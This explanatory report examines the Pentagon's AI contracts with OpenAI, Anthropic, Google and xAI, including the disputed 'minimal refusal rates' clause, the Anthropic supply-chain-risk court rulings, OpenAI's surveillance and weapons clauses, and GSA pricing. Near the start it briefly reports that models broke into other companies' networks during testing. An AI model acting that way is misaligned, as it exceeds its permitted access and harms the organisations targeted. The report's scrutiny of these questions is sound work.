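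Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to this task. She is a former safety engineer at OpenAI, and the institute is a research group critical of the AI industry. She told The Intercept that the companies' forecasts so far had offered little evidence and favoured risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to human existence. She also questioned whether the companies were fit to help design guardrails, because OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing. She considers self-reporting of this kind a conflict of interest and wants independent assessments instead.

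A company that expects to sell the next model has a conflict of interest, because it has reason to play down the model's faults and play up foreign threats that the model might help counter. But the developers may be the only people who have used an unreleased model, so the Pentagon would know less if it refused to hear from them. The companies themselves also disclosed those break-ins, which shows that self-reporting sometimes produces unwelcome news.

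How much the conflict matters depends on whether anyone at the Pentagon can check the forecasts. Soon after the awards, Khlaaf had argued that proper testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the schedule of these four contracts allowed, in an interview reproduced in the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. She also noted that the Pentagon had recently halved the office of its director of operational test and evaluation, which independently checks whether new systems work. The Pentagon was therefore asking suppliers for risk forecasts when it had fewer of its own people to question them. None of the passages The Intercept quotes requires an independent check.

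### "Autonomous systems" and the companies' red lines

All four contracts describe future "iterative refinement" of the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge who studies machine learning in war, told The Intercept that the contracts cast doubt on the limits the companies say they have placed on military use. She said Anthropic and OpenAI have spoken of "firm red lines" on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance long after signing contracts to build autonomous systems for the military.

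The wording does not establish a contradiction, because autonomous systems can include surveillance drones, driverless supply trucks and programs that patch computer networks, none of which has to be a weapon. The phrase also appears in a list of areas where the Pentagon hoped the models would improve, which is not an order to build anything. It does show that Anthropic and OpenAI accepted autonomy as a field of work from the start, and the quoted text does not separate the kinds they would support from the kinds they would not.

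Goodfriend also described engineers "working in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing". The contracts show close collaboration, but the passages The Intercept quotes refer to warfighting and intelligence in general terms, and none describes a targeting tool. The deliverables that the government blacked out may or may not include one.

Anthropic, Google and xAI did not answer The Intercept's questions about their contracts. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company's tools support "legitimate national security work", including cyber defence, and that its signed agreement contains the red lines it has announced publicly.

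### How the four agreements compare

The agreements share most of their language, which suggests that CDAO started from a common template. HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*, the record of Anthropic's agreement, is also consistent with this. It lists a potential value of $1,999,998, exactly the amount the Pentagon first committed to OpenAI. CDAO may have bought the same opening package from each company. A package of briefings, exercises and early prototypes would more plausibly cost $2 million than the $200 million in the headlines.

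| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way information sharing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tabletop exercises and risk forecasting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Company-specific tasks reported | None | Briefings on adversaries' use of AI; seminars on responsible AI | Testing and refinement of "Mission Models" | None |
| Amendment for classified networks | Refused to sign | Signed, not yet released | Signed 27 February 2026, released with redactions | Signed, not yet released |
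| Engineers placed with military units | None reported | None reported | Yes, under the February amendment | None reported |
| "System Oversight" section | None reported | None in the released pages | Blacked out in full | None in the released pages |

The differences in the table are less reliable than the similarities. OpenAI's column is the fullest partly because the government has released more documents for OpenAI than for the other companies. The Intercept notes that none of the Google or xAI documents it received has an oversight section like OpenAI's. But OpenAI's section is in the amendment for classified networks, and the government had not yet released the other companies' versions of that amendment. Google and xAI may have negotiated the same section, a weaker one or none.

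### OpenAI's February amendment and the missing passages

The amendment OpenAI signed on 27 February 2026 provides for its engineers to work inside the military and help government employees set up and use the company's system. The engineers "can be deployed to warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, which direct American operations in a region or a field such as cyberspace. One of these, US Cyber Command, already had a separate training contract with OpenAI. The clause also covers the parts of each armed service that support combatant commands.

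OpenAI had presented the involvement of its security-cleared staff as a protection against misuse. In the clause as The Intercept describes it, the engineers' job is to help the customer use the product. An engineer could both help users and guard against misuse, and working beside them would make a forbidden use easier to notice. But the two roles can conflict, particularly in a headquarters during a war. An outsider would want to know whether the engineers must report violations, to whom, and whether they can stop the work.

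The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section, which might contain the answers. Judging only by its title, the section could let OpenAI inspect usage records, which would give the company a way to enforce its restrictions. It could also deal only with how the Pentagon supervises its own staff, which would leave enforcement to the Pentagon. The Intercept does not report a specific ground for this redaction.

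The government also removed the descriptions of deliverables added in later versions of the contracts, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Readers can therefore see that the projects grew after 2025, but not what was added.

The spending data does not fill this gap. According to HigherGov, the potential value of OpenAI's agreement has risen by one dollar since the award. Perhaps the original payment covered the extra work, or the Pentagon paid for it through another agreement.

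### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The most contested words in the release are in P00003, a modification that expanded OpenAI's 2025 agreement. Its deliverables include "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". It defines Mission Models as models built for national security work that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate form, which OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February 2026, records OpenAI's agreement to a version of P00003.

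Before publishing, The Intercept asked the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon in the FOIA case whether this was the final text. The lawyer said it was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

Speaking for OpenAI, Evans said the company "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'". He said the document was probably an earlier Pentagon draft, and that OpenAI had rejected the wording and the Pentagon had agreed to remove it.

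A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, then called The Intercept and suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released file and the executed contract. He thought the document might be a draft but was not sure what it was or why the Pentagon had released it. He promised a full account of the error and said he would look into sharing the correct version, then stopped replying.

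Days later, the Justice Department lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date. Another Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". The Intercept had not received the correct version when it published its article, and OpenAI did not provide the full contract either.

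The amendment of 27 February has a section on Mission Models under the same heading, but this time the government blacked out all the text beneath it. The agreement for classified networks therefore seems to still include this deliverable, but the public cannot see how the agreement defines it.

#### What each account explains

OpenAI's explanation is consistent with both the retraction and the signed form. Contract staff would normally put the number P00003 on a draft as well as on the final text, so the parties could have removed the clause from a draft before signing and kept the same number. The signed form, as The Intercept describes it, does not reproduce the disputed sentence.

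The draft's release is harder to explain. The request excluded drafts, and none of the released documents is marked as one. Pentagon staff would have had to pull the wrong file, black out parts of it and clear it for release without noticing. The government's lawyer would then have had to confirm it by mistake. Such mistakes do happen, and the lawyer's would be more likely if the lawyer was relying on the file the Pentagon had already released.

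OpenAI's account seems more likely, although the missing draft label, the signature and the lawyer's first answer would be easier to explain if the company had accepted the clause. In that case, OpenAI would have issued a flat denial about a document that the government has promised to produce, which would have been reckless when its staff and customers were already arguing about the deal.

The Pentagon's statement is narrower than OpenAI's. Bliss referred to "active" contracts, so the clause could have been in force for three weeks before the amendment of 27 February removed it. OpenAI's "never", if accurate, rules this out. Both statements also concern a particular phrase. The final text could contain much the same requirement in other words, for instance that models avoid "unnecessary" refusals, without making either statement false.

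The Intercept's main article refers to two documents that show the Pentagon's request, and reports that both OpenAI and the Pentagon called them drafts. The companion article quotes the clause from one document and describes the signed form as another document. The articles do not make clear whether that form is the second supposed draft. If it is, the claim that it was a draft is less convincing, because both sides had signed it.

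All sides agree that the Pentagon asked for a model with minimal refusal rates, whatever the signed contract contains. OpenAI's defence is that it turned down the language the Pentagon proposed.

#### What the clause would have required

Khlaaf says "minimal refusal" probably means "little or no safeguards". It could also mean only that the model should refuse fewer requests that are routine in a military headquarters. Consumer models refuse many of these. The public version of ChatGPT, for example, declined when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. A military customer that may lawfully plan strikes would want fewer such refusals, but could still accept a model that refuses to help with, say, spying on Americans.

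The clause does not make clear which of these the Pentagon wanted. A refusal rate is only meaningful for a particular set of requests. Refusing 1% of requests would be a nuisance if they were logistics questions, but would mean the model had almost no safeguards if they were unlawful orders. The legible text gives no target rate, does not describe the requests, and does not define "national security problem sets". OpenAI and the Pentagon could therefore have disagreed about whether a model met the clause, even if it had been in force.

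Khlaaf also has an objection that applies whatever the final wording. She thinks private companies should not make decisions in warfare that properly belong to the state, including decisions about the guardrails that limit how a state's military uses a model. She therefore disagrees with both the Pentagon's request for fewer refusals and the idea that OpenAI's refusal to grant it is adequate protection.

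#### What would settle it

The executed text of P00003 would resolve most of the dispute if it came with the signed form and something linking the two, such as a list of attachments or matching page numbers. Without that link, a corrected file would be another unsigned text numbered P00003. The drafts that the two sides exchanged in January and February, if they still exist, would show what OpenAI struck out and what replaced it.

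The blacked-out definition of Mission Models in the amendment of 27 February matters more for the models now in use. It may be only a sentence long, and the government left the corresponding sentence in P00003 legible, so it would have to explain why the later one is more sensitive. OpenAI published other clauses from the same agreement the day after signing, and it could ask the Pentagon to agree to the publication of this one too. The Intercept has a copyright suit against OpenAI, which it filed in 2024 and discloses in both articles, but it has posted both P00003 and the signed form, so readers can compare any corrected version with them.

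## What is public about the limits on military use?

### The January 2026 memorandum

The Pentagon's published policy is that suppliers should not restrict its use of AI beyond what the law requires. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth set this out on 9 January 2026 in a memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, which calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). He ordered the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment to put standard "any lawful use" language into any contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July.

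A lawful-use clause prevents a supplier from forbidding uses that the law allows. Suppose the law lets an agency buy Americans' phone-location records from a data broker and search them for patterns. A company's usage policy could otherwise forbid using its model for that search, but a lawful-use clause would let the agency go ahead. Defense One (2026) interpreted the order to mean that AI need only meet the legal standard that governs the Pentagon's use of force in general, not a higher standard specific to AI.

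The memorandum contains the phrase "any lawful use" but no model clause. *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Lee, Barna and colleagues, 2026) noted on 3 February that the Pentagon had not yet released the contract language. The exact wording could determine who decides whether a use is lawful, whether "lawful" includes compliance with the Pentagon's own directives, and what a supplier may do if it disagrees.

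In parts of the memorandum that concern those directives, Hegseth told CDAO to bring existing AI policy guidance into line with the new strategy. He also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that may waive requirements not set by statute, and his list of "blockers" to eliminate includes those in testing and certification. A contract term that relies on Pentagon policy is weaker than one that relies on a statute, because the Pentagon can change or waive its own policy.

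### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon was already asking for a lawful-use clause before the memorandum. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil in autumn 2025. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its two bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

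Anthropic gave different reasons for its limits on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. That objection might no longer apply as models improve. On surveillance, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI changes what is possible in ways that "existing law was not written to address". Better models would make this problem worse. Amodei also pointed out that US law permits domestic surveillance, according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). If he was right, a promise to use Claude only lawfully would not have prevented its use for domestic surveillance.

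The Pentagon argued that the military already answers to the law and to elected leaders, and that a supplier should not add further rules. Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose". He accused the company of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who negotiated with Amodei, told him the restrictions were "just not workable".

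Michael later stated in court that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for an exception to one of their red lines. If so, a military customer would understandably object, because an urgent operation could hardly wait for a supplier's approval. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage restrictions. Amodei said publicly that the company had never objected to a particular military operation.

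On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" or be designated a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems to prevent sabotage. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. The court noted that Hegseth was treating the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

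Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation, which he formalised on 3 March. The next morning Michael wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here," in an email that appears to have had new contract wording attached.

#### The court rulings

The Pentagon made a separate designation under each of two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. Two courts have therefore reviewed the dispute, with opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions in March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair process. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*,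 2026).

The other designation is still in force. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused in April to suspend it and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude so that it would not perform functions the Pentagon "deems contractually authorized and necessary" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The fear therefore depended partly on how the Pentagon reads its contracts, and the public cannot compare that reading with the contracts' terms.

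On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It argued that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as Law360 reported in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

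Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not bring military use back under its restrictions. Lin's order leaves the Pentagon free to choose its AI suppliers, and it has largely chosen others. By 10 September, the Pentagon had moved 90% of its classified AI workload off Anthropic's models, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026).

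### What the court filings made public

The California case produced the most detailed public account of Anthropic's military terms. The order describes a Pentagon-specific usage policy, which the firms that supplied Claude to the Pentagon had accepted. As of January 2026, this policy permitted foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. In a 2024 summary, Anthropic had listed malicious cyber operations among the uses it still banned for government customers. The company may not count authorised military hacking as malicious, but a reader of the summary could easily have thought the ban covered it.

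The order also indicates that some of the terms were not in Anthropic's own agreement with the Pentagon. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael referred to the terms of service in Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor", meaning the firm that sold directly to the Pentagon.

The court called the policy a "purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it through technology and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

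The order does not reproduce the policy's wording. The phrases "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare" come from a statement Anthropic filed. The government did not dispute them, which makes them more reliable than a claim in a blog post, but they are still summaries. It is unclear how many people an agency would have to watch before surveillance became "mass", or whether the ban on autonomous warfare covered a drone that selects a target and waits for a person to approve the strike.

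The negotiating emails between Amodei and Michael became public on 30 June 2026. They run from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, and the court describes the two men as "trading draft contract language" as well as arguing about principles. Dellinger (2026) posted the court document in *Read the Tense Emails Between the Pentagon (Former Uber Exec) and Anthropic*.

The emails suggest that Anthropic's position was less absolute than its slogans. Amodei had distinguished between defensive and offensive weapons, so Anthropic may have been willing to allow some autonomous defence. Michael told him that there was "no distinction in our world" between the two. In a 15 February email in Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei worried that some of the company's intent had been "lost in the back and forth on legal language". Shortly before the deadline, he told Michael that the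 Pentagon's latest wording seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

These drafts do not bind anyone, because Anthropic never signed a new agreement, but they are useful for judging the deal OpenAI signed the same week. OpenAI said it did not know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal. Comparing the Pentagon's last offers to Anthropic with the clauses OpenAI accepted would show whether the two companies faced the same choice.

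### OpenAI's clauses, one by one

OpenAI published six sentences of its contract with the Pentagon on 28 February 2026 and two more on 2 March. The first sentence lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", so any legal use is allowed unless another sentence prohibits it.

The same sentence requires use to be consistent with "applicable law, operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols". This adds little, because the reference to law repeats the word "lawful", the Pentagon sets its own operational requirements, and the published text does not identify any protocols. The published text also leaves open who decides whether a use is lawful, though in practice the Pentagon's lawyers would decide first. OpenAI has said that it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, but it would first have to show that the government's reading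 of the law was wrong.

#### Autonomous weapons

OpenAI's announced red line is that nobody may use its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The contract is narrower. It bans using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons", and only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon bans a model from independently directing a weapon only where some other rule requires human control. In those cases, the contract repeats the rule and gives OpenAI grounds to complain if the Pentagon breaks it. The word "independently" narrows the ban further, since a model that recommends targets to an officer is arguably not directing a weapon independently.

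It is unclear how often another rule would require human control. Under the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, the people who command and operate such a weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. A commander might satisfy this by deciding when and where to switch a weapon on, without approving each strike. A lawyer could also argue that the directive does not trigger the contractual ban, because "human judgment" is a looser requirement than "human control".

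Under the contract, the system also may not take over "other high-stakes decisions" that already require a human's approval "under the same authorities". In its red line on automated decisions, OpenAI gives "social credit" scoring as an example of what it would not support. The contract would ban such scoring only if an existing rule required a person to approve it.

The third sentence cites the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 and requires any AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems to undergo "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before deployment. This requirement could prevent the use of an unreliable system, but it would allow a fully autonomous weapon that passed its tests. OpenAI says its models could not power such a weapon because it provides them only through the cloud.

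#### Surveillance and policing in the February text

The next sentence requires the Pentagon, in its intelligence work, to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches, two surveillance and intelligence statutes, and Executive Order 12333 on intelligence activities. It also mentions Pentagon directives that require "a defined foreign intelligence purpose". The Pentagon must follow these rules with or without a contract. Because the contract repeats them, violating them would also breach the contract, which would give OpenAI a reason to end the deal.

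The contract also bans "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities". Read literally, the ban would not apply if the monitoring had almost any limit, such as an expiry date, a list of search terms or a supervisor's signature. The final phrase of the ban seems to define "unconstrained" by the laws listed in the previous sentence. If so, the ban would not cover any monitoring that those laws permit. The government could also argue that records on sale from a data broker are not "private".

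The last sentence from February rules out domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law", so here too the contract allows whatever the law allows. The 1878 Act generally keeps the military out of civilian policing unless the Constitution or Congress authorises its involvement.

#### The March additions

OpenAI's update of 2 March is firmer and bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". Unlike the February clause, it also covers constrained monitoring and information that is not private.

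However, the sentence opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which can be read in two ways. The phrase might explain the ban, in that the parties exclude such surveillance because they regard it as illegal. Or it might limit the ban, so that the Pentagon may still carry out any domestic surveillance the law permits. The second reading would make the sentence almost useless, since "all lawful purposes" already excludes illegal surveillance. Courts generally prefer an interpretation that gives each clause some effect, which favours the first reading.

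The other new sentence also supports the first reading. In it, the Pentagon "understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Agencies can often buy data that they would need a warrant to demand from a phone company. A ban on using OpenAI's models to monitor Americans with such data would forbid something that may well be legal, which makes this the clearest place where the published wording goes beyond existing law.

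"Intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave room for disagreement. An analyst monitoring a foreigner abroad will also see messages from Americans who write to that person, and could call the surveillance of those Americans incidental. It is less clear whether a later search of those messages for a particular American's name would be deliberate monitoring. The protection also covers only "U.S. persons and nationals". In surveillance law, "U.S. persons" generally means citizens and permanent residents, so a foreign student in Chicago would probably fall outside it.

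Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* gives a harder example: an AI reads every message in a large database and gives each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score. The essay argues that this is currently legal and that nothing in OpenAI's contract appears to prevent it. The argument is strong against the February text, because the government could add a few procedural limits to a search and call it constrained. It is weaker against the March text, because scoring every citizen's loyalty would be hard to call unintentional. To defend the practice under that text, the Pentagon would have to argue that analysing data it already holds is not "monitoring", or rely on the words "consistent with applicable laws".

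### Does the contract fix today's laws in place?

Many of the clauses depend on other rules, which could change. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so use of its models must meet the current standards even if the government later relaxes them.

The published text identifies a particular version of only one document, Directive 3000.09, which it dates 25 January 2023. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" are part of the laws' names. Congress has amended both laws many times, and a lawyer who cites them normally means the current version. The contract gives no date for Executive Order 12333, which a president can amend without Congress. "Applicable law" and "applicable DoD directives" would usually mean the rules that apply when someone uses the system.

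Even the date on the directive may protect less than it seems to, because it appears in the sentence about testing, while the ban on independently directing weapons depends on "Department policy", which is undated. If the Pentagon dropped a requirement for human control, it might still have to test its systems to the 2023 standard, but the ban could narrow along with the policy.

A presidential memorandum known as NSPM-11 requires the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. An update could make the rules stricter or looser. The memorandum also directs national security officials to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. A company that insisted on an older, stricter version of a rule could therefore risk losing its contracts.

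OpenAI's claim may still be correct. Contracts often include a general clause on how to interpret references to laws, and one sentence there could tie every reference to the law as it stood when the contract was signed. OpenAI has not published such a sentence. If one exists, it would be more useful to outsiders than most of the wording in the post, and publishing it seems unlikely to reveal any secret.

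### OpenAI's defence and "regulation by contract"

OpenAI's main defence is that the contract is only one layer of protection, alongside cloud deployment, its own safeguards and staff with security clearances. It says other companies had reduced their models' guardrails for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could neither enforce its Pentagon policy technically nor see whether users complied, which gives this criticism some support.

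OpenAI's technical safeguards could block a lawful use that the Pentagon wants. OpenAI says it has full discretion over those safeguards, but the contract gives the Pentagon the right to use the system for all lawful purposes. The published excerpt does not establish which takes priority.

OpenAI also says that the Pentagon regards mass domestic surveillance as illegal and had no plans for it, and that the contract explicitly excludes it from lawful use. None of the February sentences states this exclusion directly, although the March additions come closer. Amodei and the Pentagon may have disagreed partly because they meant different things by "mass domestic surveillance". Tapping millions of phones without warrants would be illegal, but using AI to combine purchased records on millions of people might not be, so a promise to obey the law would do little to reassure a company worried about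 the second practice.

Alan Rozenshtein and Brad Carson, the lawyers who doubted OpenAI's assurance about the NSA, wanted to see binding contract language. Jessica Tillipman, who heads government procurement law studies at George Washington University, has a more basic concern. She argues that procurement contracts are increasingly setting the rules for military AI in place of laws and regulations, according to the university's *The Pentagon's AI Contracts* (2026). She calls this "regulation by contract" and says it may be poorly suited to surveillance, autonomous weapons and the oversight of intelligence agencies.

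Her objection applies to Anthropic's restrictions as much as to OpenAI's. The parties to a contract can change it without telling anyone else, and a citizen the government has spied on generally cannot sue to enforce it. Suppliers may also agree to different limits, so what the military may do depends on which model it uses. A statute applies whichever model the military uses, and anyone can read it.

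The Pentagon could cite the same concern to support its view that the law should set the limits. That argument would be more persuasive if the law already dealt with the uses at issue. In the defence act for 2026, Congress took a small step by requiring a Pentagon team to develop frameworks for AI models that cover compliance with ethical principles. But Lee and colleagues thought the January memorandum pointed to an approach favouring speed and fewer constraints. Until Congress sets firmer limits, a contract may be the only binding way to forbid a use that is legal but dangerous.

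### Google, xAI and the May 2026 agreements

The other companies have not published comparable clauses, so the evidence on their limits comes from press reports and officials' remarks. On 27 February, Fortune (2026) reported that xAI and OpenAI had accepted Pentagon contracts allowing their models to be used for all lawful purposes. Language from OpenAI's contract became public soon afterwards, but none from xAI's has, so readers can check Fortune's description only for OpenAI.

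There is some reason to think the companies have similar terms. Michael said he wanted to give all of them "the same exact terms", according to a second Fortune article (2026), published on 7 March. By then xAI was already in classified use, and the Pentagon was still trying to bring Google in. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company. If the Pentagon did so, Google and xAI may have the same restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons as OpenAI.

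A remark by Hegseth suggests otherwise, at least for the early agreements. At the 24 February meeting, he told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had "never raised" such concerns. OpenAI announced limits on the same two subjects four days later, so he may have been exaggerating, or the remark may soon have become outdated. Still, it makes it less likely that xAI had negotiated similar limits by the time of the meeting. Outsiders also have a particular reason to compare xAI's terms with the others, because Michael's financial disclosures show that he held stock in xAI, according to The Next Web.

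The 2025 documents that The Intercept obtained are not enough to determine the limits on military use of Google's AI, because the government has not released the company's later amendment for classified networks.

For the May 2026 agreements, the only public wording on limits is still the phrase "lawful operational use" in the War Department's press release, and it may not appear in any of the agreements. The phrase resembles the "any lawful use" language that Hegseth had ordered in January. "Operational" could limit the permission to military operations, or it could be a press officer's wording that wasn't meant to limit anything.

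The phrase also leaves unresolved Warren's questions about whether all eight companies have the same terms and whether OpenAI's had changed. It is even harder to interpret for the cloud providers. A lawful-use clause in Amazon's agreement might cover only Amazon's own services, or it might also cover models that other developers sell through its cloud, in which case a developer's restrictions could conflict with what Amazon had promised the Pentagon.

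This secrecy affects the companies' bargaining as well as what the public knows. In February more than 330 employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI signed an open letter in support of Anthropic. They wrote that the government was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that a rival would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". A company that could read its competitors' terms could tell whether a demand to drop a restriction was standard.

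The table grades how much is public about each company's terms with the Pentagon. "Excerpt public" means that some contract wording is available, and "described only" means that only a summary by a company, an official or a reporter is available. No company's terms qualify as "full text public". The grades exclude general usage policies because a contract can override them.

| Company | Lawful-use clause | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans | Domestic law enforcement | Other high-stakes decisions |
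|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (terms before the dispute) | None; Anthropic refused one without exceptions | Described only | Described only | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI (February and March 2026) | Excerpt public | Excerpt public | Excerpt public | Excerpt public | Excerpt public |
| Google | Described only | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | Described only | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
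| Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Oracle and Reflection | Described only | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

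## What is public about the discounted offers to all federal agencies?

GSA posts the headline price of each AI offer in its OneGov programme, including what civilian agencies pay for ChatGPT and Claude, but it does not post the agreements themselves. In 2026 it also published a draft of the terms it wanted from all AI sellers, which is more informative than any of the individual offers.

### How an agency buys through OneGov

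GSA negotiates a price and baseline terms with the company that makes a product, and agencies then order at that price. GSA's *OneGov IT*, the programme's public listing, had 23 discounts in August 2026, most of them available through GSA's schedule (in full, the Multiple Award Schedule). GSA wants to contract directly with the makers in the long run, but it ran many of the early offers through resellers. For OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, the buying instructions in GSA's *Buy SI* are still to contact a reseller. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's new name for AI.)

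A OneGov price does not commit an agency to buy anything. An agency that wants to buy must place its own order and follow the usual schedule rules, which include getting quotes and documenting that sellers had a fair opportunity to compete. It also needs its own security approval for the product. An agency may authorise one of its contractors to order at the same price. When Anthropic's offer began, each branch of government kept its own procurement process and no agency had to use Claude, according to PYMNTS.

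Because the prices were so low, outsiders could see that an offer existed but could not reliably tell from procurement data which agencies had accepted it. An agency's $1 order for ChatGPT was far below the $15,000 threshold for procurement records, so the agency did not have to report it. At $1 per user, an order for Claude would have needed more than 15,000 users to reach the threshold. Larger orders should reappear in the data now that OpenAI and Anthropic charge by use.

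### Prices and expiry dates

GSA announced OpenAI's offer on 6 August 2025 and Anthropic's on 12 August. It said xAI's offer, at 42 cents, had the "lowest price and longest duration to date", though Perplexity, which sells an AI search service, later offered a lower price. The table combines GSA's August 2026 listing with the prices on its buying page as of 25 November.

| Company and product | First price | First expiry date in GSA's listing | Terms in late November 2026 | Who may buy now |
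|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency for a year | 30 September 2026 | 50% off tokens until 31 December 2028 | All federal branches; state, local, territorial and tribal governments |
| Anthropic, Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government | $1 per user | 30 September 2026 | 40% off tokens until January 2029 | All federal; state, local, territorial and tribal governments |
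| Google, Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency for a year | 30 September 2026 | Same price until 28 February 2027 | All federal |
| xAI, Grok for Government | $0.42 per department, agency or bureau | 14 March 2027 | Unchanged | All federal |
| Perplexity, Enterprise Pro for Government | $0.25 per agency | 31 March 2027 | Unchanged | All federal |

Other technology companies included AI in broader offers. Microsoft offered its Copilot assistant free for the first year, along with discounts on its office software. Amazon offered agencies a combined total of up to $1 billion in credits for cloud and AI services.

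The terms of even these simple offers are hard to establish from announcements alone. In the headline of its 2025 release on Anthropic, GSA promised Claude to all branches of government "for just $1", but its later listing gave the price as $1 per user. For an agency with 10,000 users, that is the difference between $1 and $10,000. Carahsoft, the reseller that handles the offer, also gave a different end date for the price. Its *OneGov Initiative* page listed 10 August 2026, seven weeks before the date in GSA's listing.

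### What happened when the first prices ran out

GSA's listing gave an expiry date for each introductory price but no price after that date. In August 2026 a GSA official disclosed that the agency had already agreed to extend some OneGov deals, as Robles (2026) reported in *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B*. The public learned the terms for the three largest AI offers much closer to the expiry date, and in Google's case after it.

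GSA announced OpenAI's new terms on 10 September, 20 days before the old ones expired. Anthropic first extended its $1 price to 31 October, according to *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026). It announced a replacement four days before that date. Google also received an extension in September, which ran out on Sunday 15 November. GSA's website showed a second extension two days later. Google refused to comment on the second extension, according to *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026).

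The renewal prices for OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore public only as percentage discounts. Both companies now charge by the token, the small unit of text that a model reads and writes, but GSA's buying page does not give the price per token before the discount. A reader could take 50% off OpenAI's ordinary price list, but would have to assume that the discount applies to that list.

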